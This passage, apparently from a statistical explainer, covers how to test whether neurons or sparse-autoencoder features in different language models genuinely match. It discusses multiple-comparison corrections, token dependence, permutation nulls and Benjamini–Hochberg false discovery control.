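The Bonferroni correction gives a value for $z$. The probability of at least one false match among $NM$ pairs is at most $NMp$, whether or not the pairs are independent. Setting this bound to 5 percent for GPT-2 medium's 9.66 billion pairs gives $p = 0.05/(9.66\times10^9)$, or about $5\times10^{-12}$. A normal variable has that probability of exceeding its mean by more than 6.8 standard deviations, so $z$ is about 6.8.

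With 100 million independent samples, the cutoff is about 0.0007. It is 0.068 with 10,000 samples, and it reaches 0.50 only when the number of samples falls to about 156. (Fisher's approximation is slightly lenient this far into the tail, and the exact formula for Gaussian data gives about 163.)

The number of false matches changes sharply around these values. The table assumes that no unit has a real counterpart and that candidates are independent.

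| Standard deviations above zero | Cutoff, 10,000 samples | Cutoff, 100 million samples | Expected falsely matched units, of 98,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0003 | all |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 93,900 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.0005 | 2,700 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.0006 | 10 |
| 6.8 | 0.068 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |

Hero and Rajaratnam call this jump a phase transition and calculate where it happens. For 500 unrelated variables, the critical cutoff is 0.188 with 550 samples, 0.344 with 150 and 0.961 with 10.

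The number of samples matters far more than the number of candidates. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) gives an example with 60 samples of independent variables. The highest absolute correlation with one chosen variable tends to rise as the number of variables grows from 800 to 6,400, but by Fisher's formula, the typical highest value rises only from about 0.40 to 0.46. The best combination of four irrelevant variables correlates even more strongly, so chance matches are a greater concern in studies that predict one unit from several.

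*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows why the growth is slow. Under mild conditions, the expected highest score among $M$ unrelated comparisons exceeds the average score by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log M}$. The paper focuses on studies that compare whole layers and report the most similar pair. In these studies, deeper models can look more alike only because they have more pairs of layers to search.

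At 100 million independent samples, a correlation cutoff of 0.5 is more than 700 times as high as needed to exclude sampling noise. The cutoff therefore serves almost entirely to set how close a match must be. A test that only excluded noise would accept correlations as low as 0.001, so a useful test would have to compare the correlation with some larger minimum instead of zero.

### The same calculation for cosines

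The calculation also applies to SAE directions. Hero and Rajaratnam centre and scale each variable's $n$ observations and represent them as a point on a sphere in $n-1$ dimensions. The correlation between two variables is then the cosine between their points. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions therefore has the same distribution as the correlation between two unrelated Gaussian variables with $d+1$ observations each.

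The Bonferroni cutoff is about 0.23 for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia-160M SAEs, which have 768 dimensions and 32,768 features each, and about 0.11 for their Llama 3 8B SAEs. A cutoff of 0.7 is well above both. For the TinyStories-1M SAEs, which have 64 dimensions and 64 features, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.49, so a cutoff of 0.5 would barely exclude chance matches. More text would not lower these cutoffs, because the number of dimensions is fixed. The true chance level may be higher, because real feature directions are unevenly spread.

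### Candidates that duplicate each other

Many neurons in a model are near-duplicates. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. If one of them correlates with an unrelated unit by accident, the others probably do too, so the 105 neurons provide far fewer than 105 independent opportunities for a false match.

If the 98,304 candidates consisted of about 9,830 groups of ten exact copies, the probability that a unit has a false match at a $p$ of 0.00001 would be 9.4 percent instead of 63 percent. Copies among the tested units don't change the expected number of false matches, but they make false matches occur in groups, because a unit's nine copies match whenever it does.

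Geneticists have the same problem when they test many genetic variants for an association with a disease, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues (2008), in *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, propose counting each block of linked variants as one test. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* uses another method to remove linked variants, which reduces 7,519,176 variants to 431,896 independent tests.

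A matching study has duplicates on both sides, as do the blood measurements and genetic variants in *Exome-wide association analysis reveals novel coding sequence variants associated with lipid traits*. The paper uses the eigenvalues of correlation matrices to count its four related blood measurements as 3.41 independent ones and its variants as 54,463. Multiplying these gives 185,719 independent tests, compared with the 262,684 actually run.

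If only a tenth of the candidates on each side were distinct, GPT-2 medium would have about 97 million comparisons, and the required $z$ would fall from 6.8 to 6.1. With 10,000 samples, the cutoff would fall from 0.068 to 0.061. Duplicate candidates therefore make the Bonferroni cutoff only slightly too strict, but they can make the expected number of false matches at a lenient cutoff several times too high.

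### Tokens that depend on each other

So far, each token has counted as an independent observation. But in real text, a passage about cosmology may go on for pages, and a feature that responds to cosmology will fire repeatedly.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how long the effect lasts in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature fired, the model's activations typically stayed more aligned than usual with the feature's direction for 512 tokens, the longest gap tested. In text made by joining sentences from unrelated documents, the extra alignment disappeared much sooner. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance of a token's activation vector. However, any 500 vectors would account for some of that variance.

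The usual remedy is to replace $n$ in Fisher's formula with an effective sample size $\nu$, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Medrano and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$\frac{n}{\nu}=1+2\sum_{k\ge 1}\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{n}\Bigr)\gamma_k\,\rho_k$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation of the first unit's activation with its own activation $k$ tokens earlier, and $\gamma_k$ is the same for the second unit. Because the formula multiplies the two, dependence between tokens matters only if both units' activations are correlated with their own earlier values. If both correlations are multiplied by 0.9 with each additional token of separation, $\nu$ is about a tenth of $n$. If they are multiplied by 0.99, it is about a hundredth, so 100 million tokens count as 1 million independent ones and the noise cutoff rises from 0.0007 to 0.007.

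Luo and colleagues found that real persistence has a longer tail, falling roughly as $k^{-0.32}$. If both units' activations followed that curve for 512 tokens and then became independent, $\nu$ would be about $n/50$, and the cutoff would be 0.005. This estimate is probably pessimistic for SAE features, because a feature's activation often returns to zero while the model's activations remain aligned with the feature's direction.

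Counting each text as one observation is even more cautious. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), which analyses conversations with language models turn by turn, uses the number of conversations as the lowest possible effective sample size. GPT-2 processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so 100 million tokens fill at least 97,600 of its context windows. If each window counted as one observation, the noise cutoff would be only 0.022. For the 5 million tokens that Nandan and colleagues used with GPT-2 small, it would be 0.09. For units that fire in many different texts, dependence between tokens therefore does not justify a cutoff anywhere near 0.5.

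In other fields, dependence between measurements can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives examples in which 40 years of monthly measurements, 480 in all, are equivalent to only about 50 or 25 independent ones for estimating a correlation.

Units also differ in how persistent their activity is, so the same correlation can be stronger evidence for one unit than for another. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed eight features of speech from brain recordings of 121 people listening to a story. One feature was a very narrow frequency band of the speech's changing loudness, which carries almost no information about what the speaker says. It gave some of the highest correlations because such a regular signal is easy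 to match. But when compared with what chance would produce for that signal, far fewer of its correlations were significant than for the other features. A neuron that slowly tracks the subject of a document could show high correlations for the same reason.

### Features that rarely fire

The Gaussian formula can fail badly for features that fire only a handful of times. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) proves that if the candidates are independent and Gaussian, the distribution of the highest chance correlation does not depend on the distribution of the tested variable, so skew in that variable alone is not a problem. But the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues count as universal are very skewed, and a close counterpart of a skewed neuron has to be skewed too, so it cannot be Gaussian.

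As an extreme case, suppose every unit in both models fires on exactly one random token out of 100 million. Two units have a $10^{-8}$ chance of firing on the same token, which would give them a correlation of 1. Among 9.66 billion pairs, about 97 would match perfectly by chance. Under the Gaussian formula, the probability that a pair reaches a correlation of even 0.001 is below $10^{-22}$.

If each unit fired equally strongly on two random tokens, about 390 pairs would share one token by chance, which would give them a correlation of 0.5. With three firings each, a pair would have to share two tokens to pass 0.5, and the expected number of such pairs drops to 0.00002. A few firings are therefore enough to rule out chance matches, as long as the firings are independent and similar in strength. One very strong firing can dominate a correlation and make chance matches a problem again.

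Firings within a document are usually not independent. Suppose each unit is active throughout one randomly chosen context window of 1,024 tokens and silent everywhere else. These units would pass the test used by Luo and colleagues, who analysed only features that had fired at least 256 times. Two units share the same window with a probability of about 0.00001, and they then correlate perfectly. With 98,304 units in each model, 63 percent would have a perfect counterpart in the other model by chance, and no correlation cutoff could remove these matches. Counting the documents in which a feature fires is therefore a better safeguard than counting its firings.

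Some statistical tests depend less on the shape of the data. Hutson (2019), in *A robust Pearson correlation test for a general point null*, uses resampling to keep the rate of false positives close to its intended level across various distributions. For matching, a permutation test can preserve each feature's real firing pattern while breaking its link to the other model. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* warns that simulating the null becomes extremely computationally intensive with $10^{10}$ variables, about the number of pairs in GPT-2 medium.

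## How do permutations give each feature a p-value?

A permutation test builds its null distribution from the data, so it doesn't require a formula for how activations are distributed. A researcher shuffles one model's inputs so that they no longer line up with the other model's, matches the units again, and sees how high the scores get by chance.

### The algorithm

Suppose models A and B have processed the same inputs, and unit $i$ of A has an observed best-match score $s_i$. The test has five steps.

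1. Shuffle the order of model B's inputs, moving all of B's units together.
2. Score every unit of A against every unit of B again.
3. Record each A unit's new highest score, whichever candidate it comes from.
4. Repeat these steps $K$ times with fresh shuffles.
5. For each unit, count the shuffles $b_i$ in which the new highest score was at least $s_i$, and compute

$$p_i=\frac{1+b_i}{K+1}$$

The shuffle moves all of B's units together, so near-duplicate neurons in B remain near-duplicates. The null therefore reflects how much the candidates actually differ from one another, and there is no need to estimate how many are effectively independent.

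The weekday example is small enough to check every shuffle. Unit U fires on "Monday" and "Friday", and its best match is P, with a correlation of 0.94. Each shuffle of model B's eight tokens puts two of them in the places where U fires, and all 28 possible pairs are equally likely. Two of the pairs give a best match of at least 0.94, so the p-value is 2/28, or about 0.07. One is the original pair, and the other is the two occurrences of "on", which make Q correlate perfectly with U.

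If the researcher had rescored only P after each shuffle, they would have missed Q's perfect match and computed a p-value of 1/28, half the correct value. The error is far worse with thousands of candidates, because the observed score is the best of thousands while each null score comes from a single candidate.

Gröger and colleagues demonstrated this error in a simulation. They built two artificial models with 2 to 128 layers of pure noise, compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, and reported the similarity of the most similar pair. When they corrected each pair separately and then took the maximum, the reported similarity still rose with the number of layers. It stayed flat when they took the maximum inside every shuffle. Their rule is that "the null distribution must match the entire analysis pipeline".

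### Why the formula adds 1

If a unit has no real counterpart, its observed score is another draw from the null distribution. Each of the $K+1$ scores is then equally likely to be the highest, so the observed score ranks first with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is also its p-value in that case. More generally, the probability of a p-value at or below any level $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, and ties can only lower it.

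Without the 1, a unit whose score is higher than in every shuffle would have a p-value of zero and pass any threshold. With 99 shuffles, that would happen to about 983 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons even if none of them had a real counterpart. Gröger and colleagues take the corrected formula from Phipson and Smyth's 2010 paper, *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*.

### What to shuffle

The argument that all ranks are equally likely depends on exchangeability, which means that under the null, the shuffled data are as probable as the original data. Single tokens are not exchangeable, because shuffling them breaks the link between the models and also breaks up the long runs in which a unit stays active. The null scores then look like those of independent tokens and are too low.

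For example, if dependence between tokens cuts the effective sample size to a fiftieth, chance correlations spread about seven times as widely as they do when tokens are shuffled. For a single pair chosen in advance, a correlation half a standard deviation above zero would appear to be 3.5 standard deviations above it, and its p-value would be 0.0002 instead of 0.31.

As a remedy, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling blocks of data while leaving the inside of each block intact. For a language model, the natural block is a document or a context window. In the earlier hypothetical, each unit is active throughout one random context window, and 63 percent of the units have a perfect counterpart by chance. Shuffling tokens would almost never reproduce a perfect match, so every unit with a perfect counterpart would get the lowest possible p-value. Shuffling whole windows reproduces a perfect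 match about 63 percent of the time, so those units get a p-value of about 0.63.

Shuffling windows keeps the first token of each window lined up with the first token of another, so it tests whether two units have more in common than a response to position. Two neurons that respond only to the marker at the beginning of a text would correlate perfectly after every shuffle. Their p-value would be 1, even though they do the same thing.

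Another option is a circular shift, which slides model B's record along by some number of tokens and moves the part that runs off the end to the beginning. This preserves nearly all the dependence between neighbouring tokens. Unless the shift is a multiple of the window length, the windows in the two models' records also no longer start at the same positions, so the two marker neurons would get a low p-value.

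### Rematching at every shift

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, used circular shifts to test whether three models that process video, audio and text share SAE features. They selected the 184 to 190 features in each model that best tracked the brain responses of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. For each pair of models, they then matched these features one to one to maximise the total absolute correlation over 13,383 moments of the show.

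They repeated the one-to-one matching from scratch at each of 12,044 shifts. They left out shifts of less than 5 percent of the record's length in either direction, because the two series would still nearly line up. Without a shift, the average correlation of the matched features was between 0.51 and 0.53 for the three pairs of models. The highest average at any shift was 0.039, so the p-value for each pair was 1/12,045, the lowest possible.

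This is strong evidence that the selected features are related across models, but the test gives one p-value for the whole set. An average of 0.53 could come from 185 moderate matches or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. Zhang and colleagues could have kept each feature's matched correlation at every shift and computed 185 p-values. They used 12,044 shifts, and 3,699 would be enough even if only one of the 185 features passed at an FDR of 5 percent.

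The shifts also do not repeat the selection of features, and features that follow the same brain responses in two models are likely to correlate with each other. As a comparison, Zhang and colleagues matched random sets of other features and found average correlations of only about 0.04. But each random set contained only 1 or 2 percent of a model's features, so even if every feature had a perfect counterpart, that counterpart would rarely have been in the other set. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the features that follow brain activity are more universal than the rest.

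### Calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues also use the shuffles to measure how far a similarity score exceeds the chance level. They sort the observed score together with the $K$ null scores and take the value $\tau_\alpha$ at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ from the bottom. With 200 shuffles and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 191st of 201 scores. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau_\alpha}{s_{\max}-\tau_\alpha},\,0\right)$$

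where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. Anything at or below the chance level becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if $\tau_\alpha$ is 0.50, but 0.56 if $\tau_\alpha$ is 0.10.

They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They ran 1,024 images and their accompanying texts through 204 pairs of vision and language models, and reported the most similar pair of layers for each pair of models. They applied each shuffle to all layers at once so that the null distribution accounted for selecting the most similar pair.

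They compared two kinds of similarity measure. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Neighbourhood measures compare each input's nearest neighbours in the two models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Raw score | Calibrated score |
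|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, corrected for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours among the nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours among the nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the apparent global convergence disappears, while the neighbourhood trend survives. The larger search in deeper models had inflated the global scores, and so had width, because the chance level of CKA rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. The second row of the table suggests that depth matters considerably, because the corrected version of CKA already removes most of the effect of width and its trend still disappears entirely. Neighbourhood measures have a much lower chance level. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models share on average 10/1,023, or about 1 percent, of their 10 nearest neighbours.

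From this, Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local relationships between inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "local". The neighbourhood measures depend only on which inputs are related, whereas the global ones also depend on how far apart the inputs are. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all of each model's inputs by the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. After the same calibration, this measure also rose with capability. When the distances had to agree as well, the trend weakened at both local and global scales. Both sets of results fit better with the view that models converge on which inputs are related, whether locally or globally.

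All 204 pairs of models were significantly similar by both kinds of measure, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give. The p-values could not distinguish between the measures, so the finding depends entirely on the calibrated scores. Calibration would change the scores much less for neurons matched over 100 million tokens, where the chance level is around 0.005 and a correlation of 0.50 would become 0.497.

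### How many shuffles are enough?

Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, which is plenty for a single comparison at the 5 percent level. A study of 98,304 neurons needs far more. To control the FDR at 5 percent, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts $R$ neurons only if the $R$ lowest p-values are all at most $0.05R/98{,}304$. No p-value can be lower than $1/(K+1)$, so accepting $R$ neurons requires

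$$K+1\ \ge\ \frac{98{,}304}{0.05\,R}=\frac{1{,}966{,}080}{R}$$

| Shuffles | Fewest neurons that the procedure can accept |
|---|---|
| 200 | 9,782 |
| 999 | 1,967 |
| 1,569 | 1,253 |
| 9,999 | 197 |
| 99,999 | 20 |
| 1,966,079 | 1 |

The third row covers the 1,253 neurons that passed the cutoff of 0.5 in GPT-2 medium. With 1,569 shuffles, the procedure could accept all of them if no shuffle matched or beat any of their scores. With fewer shuffles, it would accept none of them unless other neurons also reached the lowest p-value.

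This limit can make real matches indistinguishable from lucky ones. Suppose 1,000 neurons have real counterparts and a researcher runs 999 shuffles. All 1,000 get the lowest possible p-value, 0.001, but so do about 97 of the other 97,304 by luck. Accepting every neuron with that p-value would mean a false share of almost 9 percent, so it is correct that the procedure doesn't accept them. More shuffles would separate the real matches from the lucky ones.

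They would also take a lot of computing time. Each shuffle of GPT-2 medium requires recomputing 9.66 billion correlations over 100 million tokens, or about $10^{18}$ multiplications. A machine that performs $10^{14}$ a second would take 2.7 hours per shuffle, about 175 days for 1,569 shuffles and roughly 600 years for 1,966,079. Using 1 million tokens would cut these times by a factor of a hundred but make the correlations noisier.

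### Cheaper ways to get small p-values

The simplest shortcut is to pool the null scores of all units. Each shuffle of GPT-2 medium produces 98,304 null scores, so 20 shuffles produce 1,966,080. Comparing each neuron's observed score with the whole pool gives p-values low enough to accept a single neuron.

Pooling assumes that every unit has the same null distribution, but the distribution depends on how rarely and how persistently a unit fires. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 units are active in long bursts and reach a score of 0.3 in a tenth of all shuffles, while the other 99,000 never do. The pooled p-value for a score of 0.3 is then 0.001 for every unit, when it should be 0.1 for the bursty units and practically zero for the others. If no unit had a real counterpart, the pooled null would correctly predict 100 units above 0.3, but all 100 would be bursty. Pooling is therefore safer for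 estimating how many matches are false than for deciding which ones to believe. The scores from one shuffle also depend on each other, so 2 million scores from 20 shuffles contain much less information than 2 million independent ones.

A compromise is to pool only among units that fire about equally often. With 20 groups of roughly 4,900 neurons each, about 400 shuffles would be enough to accept a single neuron. Grouping units by the number of documents they fire in is probably better than grouping them by the share of tokens they fire on, because firings within one document are not independent.

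Researchers can also keep a separate null for each unit, fit a smooth curve to it, and read small p-values off the curve's tail. Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) do this with null scores from circular shifts in *INTENSE*, a tool that tests which neurons in a mouse's brain respond to which aspects of its behaviour. To be accepted, a neuron must pass separate thresholds for chance (a p-value below 0.001) and strength (at least 0.04 bits of information about the behaviour). When they applied the same criterion to recordings whose alignment with behaviour they had destroyed, they estimated that 2 to 3 percent of the accepted pairs were false. Anyone who relies on a fitted tail should run a check like this.

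The curve can miss rare events that the shuffles did not produce. If a unit is active in only one of 97,656 windows, and 10 candidates are each active in a different single window, a shuffle has a probability of about 0.0001 of producing a perfect match. A set of 1,000 shuffles would have a 90 percent chance of including no such match. In that case, a curve fitted to the low scores from those shuffles would give a perfect match a p-value of almost zero instead of about 0.0001.

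Sequential permutation avoids that assumption. The researcher stops testing a unit once, say, 10 null scores have reached its observed score, and divides 10 by the number of shuffles so far to get its p-value. A unit with a p-value near 0.5 drops out after about 20 shuffles. With a limit of 1,569 shuffles, the average unit without a real counterpart would need only about 60. If GPT-2 medium had 1,253 neurons with real counterparts, the total computing time would fall by about 95 percent, from 175 days to 9. Neurons with real counterparts still go through every shuffle, so sequential testing doesn't change the number of shuffles needed to accept a short list.

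### One cutoff for all units

The Westfall-Young method avoids the resolution problem by using one null for all units instead of a separate null for each. After each shuffle, the researcher records only the highest score between any unit and any candidate. The value that this maximum exceeds in 5 percent of shuffles becomes the cutoff for every unit, which limits the family-wise error rate to about 5 percent. A few hundred shuffles are enough, however many units there are. Gröger and colleagues apply the same idea in their null for the best pair of layers.

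Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a maximum of this kind on about 32,000 SAE features of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They tested whether any feature was more active in the model's philosophical answers to introspective questions than in its answers to practical questions, such as how to change a tyre. The largest difference in average activation was 31.55. When they assigned the answers to the two groups at random 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and was usually below 3.34.

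They used this only to show that at least one feature differed, but the same 200 maxima could also set a cutoff for the other features. Their top-ranked feature, which they ranked by a different score, has a difference of 11.87 and would pass easily. One weakness is that they shuffled individual answers, although up to 100 came from the same question and probably resembled each other. Shuffling whole questions would give a wider null distribution, but it could be much wider without closing the 22-fold gap.

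The common cutoff depends on whichever units produce the highest scores by chance. If a model contains even a few units that are active in a single window, they may produce a perfect match in most shuffles. The cutoff for every other unit then rises to 1, and a neuron with a correlation of 0.9 over thousands of documents fails. Tested against its own null, the same neuron would get the lowest possible p-value. First removing units that fire in only a few documents would prevent much of this. Another solution is to convert each unit's score to a p-value using its own null, then record the lowest p-value in each shuffle, but that again requires enough shuffles to tell very small p-values apart.

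## How does the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure decide which matches to accept?

Once each unit has a p-value, the researcher must decide how low it has to be for a match to count. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) sets this threshold using the whole list of p-values and makes it more lenient when many of them are low.

### Ranking the p-values

Suppose a researcher has tested $N$ units and wants an FDR of at most $q$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has three steps.

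1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(N)}$.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le qk/N$.
3. Accept the units ranked 1 to $k$, or none if no rank meets the condition.

The table works through ten invented p-values at $q=0.05$.

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | yes |
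| 3 | 0.008 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.050 | no |

BH accepts five units. Without any correction, the researcher would accept the seven with p-values up to 0.05. The Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value of at most 0.05/10, accepts two.

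BH finds the largest rank whose p-value meets its threshold and accepts every match up to that rank, even those that miss their own thresholds. If the third and fourth p-values were 0.016 and 0.018, the third would exceed its threshold of 0.015, but BH would still accept that match because the fifth p-value meets its threshold.

Benjamini and Hochberg also show that their rule amounts to estimating the share of false matches. If none of the ten units had a real counterpart, about $10t$ of them would have p-values at or below $t$. A cutoff of $t=0.021$ therefore gives 0.21 expected false matches among five accepted, or 4.2 percent. A cutoff of $t=0.034$ gives 0.34 among six, or 5.7 percent. BH accepts as many units as it can while keeping this estimate at or below $q$.

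BH's advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of real effects. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations with four tests, two of them with real effects, Bonferroni detected 62 percent of the real effects and BH detected 70 percent. With 32 tests, all with real effects, Bonferroni detected 42 percent and BH 65 percent.

### Why the guarantee holds for independent tests

Benjamini and Hochberg proved by induction that the FDR is at most $q$ when the tests are independent. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives a shorter proof.

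If we changed the p-value of a unit with no real counterpart to 0 and kept the others the same, BH would accept some number of units $k$, which depends only on the other p-values. BH accepts the unit exactly when its actual p-value is at most $qk/N$, and it then accepts $k$ units in total. For the unit in the table with a p-value of 0.034, $k$ is 6 and the threshold is 0.03, so BH does not accept it.

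A false match among $k$ accepted units adds $1/k$ to the false share. If the tests are independent, the unit's p-value is at most $qk/N$ with probability $qk/N$, whatever the other p-values are. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore

$$\frac{1}{k}\times\frac{qk}{N}=\frac{q}{N}$$

Because $k$ cancels, every unit without a real counterpart contributes $q/N$ to the FDR. With $N_0$ such units, the FDR is $qN_0/N$, which is at most $q$. Permutation p-values can take only certain values, so the probability may be slightly below $qk/N$, which would make the FDR slightly lower.

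### What an FDR of 5 percent promises

Suppose BH at 5 percent accepted 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, the number that passed the excess correlation cutoff of 0.5. On average, at most about 63 of them would be false matches. The p-value threshold would be $0.05\times1{,}253/98{,}304$, or about 0.00064, which is 1,253 times the Bonferroni threshold.

The average is over repetitions of the whole study, so the share of false matches in any one study can be much higher. If no neuron had a real counterpart, BH would accept nothing in at least 95 percent of studies, but in the rest, every accepted match would be false. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that this is why no procedure could cap the false share in every study.

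Storey (2002) therefore warns in *A direct approach to false discovery rates* that, among studies that accept at least one match, the average false share can be as high as $q$ divided by the probability of accepting any. If only half of all such studies found a match, an FDR of 5 percent would allow an average false share of 10 percent in those that did. This matters for a study that reports only three neurons, but makes little difference when a study would almost always accept hundreds.

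### Units that depend on each other

The units in a matching study are not independent, because they share tokens, candidates and shuffles, and near-duplicate neurons tend to get false matches together. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* describes the extreme case, in which all the tests are copies of one another and every null hypothesis is true. At $q=0.05$, BH then accepts no matches 95 percent of the time and all of them 5 percent of the time. The FDR is still 5 percent, but a study of GPT-2 medium that fell in that 5 percent would report 98,304 false matches.

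Milder dependence can also make the false share vary widely. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, simulated 3,000 genes, 2,700 of which had no real effect, with correlations as strong as those in a breast cancer study. Over 1,000 runs of BH at $q=0.10$, the false share averaged 9.1 percent. It averaged 3 percent in the 50 runs with the most tightly bunched scores and 29 percent in the 50 runs with the most spread-out scores.

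A researcher can see that spread without knowing which effects are real. Efron suggests fitting the null to the middle of the observed scores, assuming that most of those come from cases with no effect. In the breast cancer study, this method reduced the number of genes that BH accepted at 10 percent from 107 to none. Efron also assumes that at least 90 percent of all cases have no effect. That assumption might be reasonable for neurons, but not for SAE features if 42 percent of them recur between seeds.

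Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH keeps its guarantee under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset. Let $X$ be the list of all scores and $D$ any event that higher scores can only make more likely, such as "at least 100 units score above 0.5". For every unit $i$ without a real counterpart, the probability

$$P(X\in D\mid X_i=x)$$

must never fall as $x$ rises. Roughly, a high chance score for one unit must not make high scores for other units less likely. If the scores are Gaussian and only high values count as evidence, it is enough that each unit without a counterpart has no negative correlation with any other unit.

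Near-duplicate neurons fit this condition, but one-to-one matching may violate it. Matching one unit to a candidate may leave another unit with a worse one, so one score rises as the other falls. Matching on absolute correlation, as Zhang and colleagues did with their video, audio and text models, creates a different problem because it makes the tests two-sided, so strongly negative correlations also count as evidence.

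Many statisticians believed for about twenty years that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided Gaussian tests with any correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with an example in which the FDR exceeds 1.04 percent at a nominal level of 1 percent. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) showed that at a nominal level of 5 percent, the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3 percent for two-sided tests and 8.1 percent for one-sided tests. The one-sided example relies on negative correlations between tests with real effects and tests without them.

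For a guarantee under any dependence at all, Benjamini and Yekutieli run BH at a stricter level:

$$q'=\frac{q}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N}$$

For the ten p-values above, the divisor is 2.93 and the corrected procedure accepts two units, the same as Bonferroni. For 98,304 tests the divisor is about 12.1, so the researcher would run BH at 0.41 percent to guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 5 percent. Accepting 1,253 neurons would then require p-values of at most 0.000053, which would take about 18,900 shuffles instead of 1,569. On the machine assumed earlier, the computing time without shortcuts would rise from 175 days to nearly six years.

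Benjamini and Yekutieli say that this correction is very often unnecessary, and the joint distributions that require it are far from Gaussian. In *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, Shang and Guo (2026) proved that for Gaussian tests whose correlations fade with distance along the list, the worst-case inflation of the false discovery rate does not keep growing with the number of tests. Their bound is loose, however. At a nominal level of 5 percent, when no test has a real effect, they calculate bounds of 14.6 to 15.9 times that level, so the older factor of 12.1 is tighter for a model the size of GPT-2 medium.

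Plain BH therefore seems a reasonable default for matching, as long as researchers treat its 5 percent as approximate. The Gaussian failures Dobriban and Lei demonstrate are far smaller than a factor of 12. Clusters of errors are probably the bigger concern, and researchers can look for them by checking whether many accepted units are near-duplicates or share a candidate.

### Estimating how many units have no counterpart

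BH is somewhat stricter than it needs to be because it allows for the possibility that no unit has a real counterpart. Storey estimates the share that lack one, $\pi_0=N_0/N$, from the high p-values. Units without counterparts have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while most units with counterparts have low ones. Almost all p-values above some value $\lambda$ should therefore belong to units without counterparts, which gives

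$$\hat\pi_0=\frac{\text{number of p-values above }\lambda}{(1-\lambda)N}$$

If 45,000 of GPT-2 medium's neurons had p-values above 0.5, about 90,000 neurons would have no counterpart, and $\hat\pi_0$ would be 0.92. The researcher could then run BH at $0.05/0.92$, or 5.5 percent, and still expect an FDR of about 5 percent. The gain is larger when matches are more common. If 58 percent of an SAE's features had no counterpart, the researcher could run BH at 8.6 percent.

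The estimate $\hat\pi_0$ is unreliable for short lists of p-values. Only one of the ten p-values in the table is above 0.5, so $\hat\pi_0$ is 0.2, and Storey's method accepts eight units, including the one with a p-value of 0.2. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.4 raises $\hat\pi_0$ to 0.33, and the method then accepts seven. A study of thousands of units has far more high p-values to count, although strong dependence can make the count misleading. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) notes that Storey and colleagues later established FDR control under weak dependence.

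The remainder, $1-\hat\pi_0$, estimates the universal fraction without a similarity cutoff. It tends to be too low, because some units with real counterparts also have high p-values. But it also counts real but very weak relationships, so over 100 million tokens it might approach 100 percent for neurons that have very little in common.

### The weakest accepted matches

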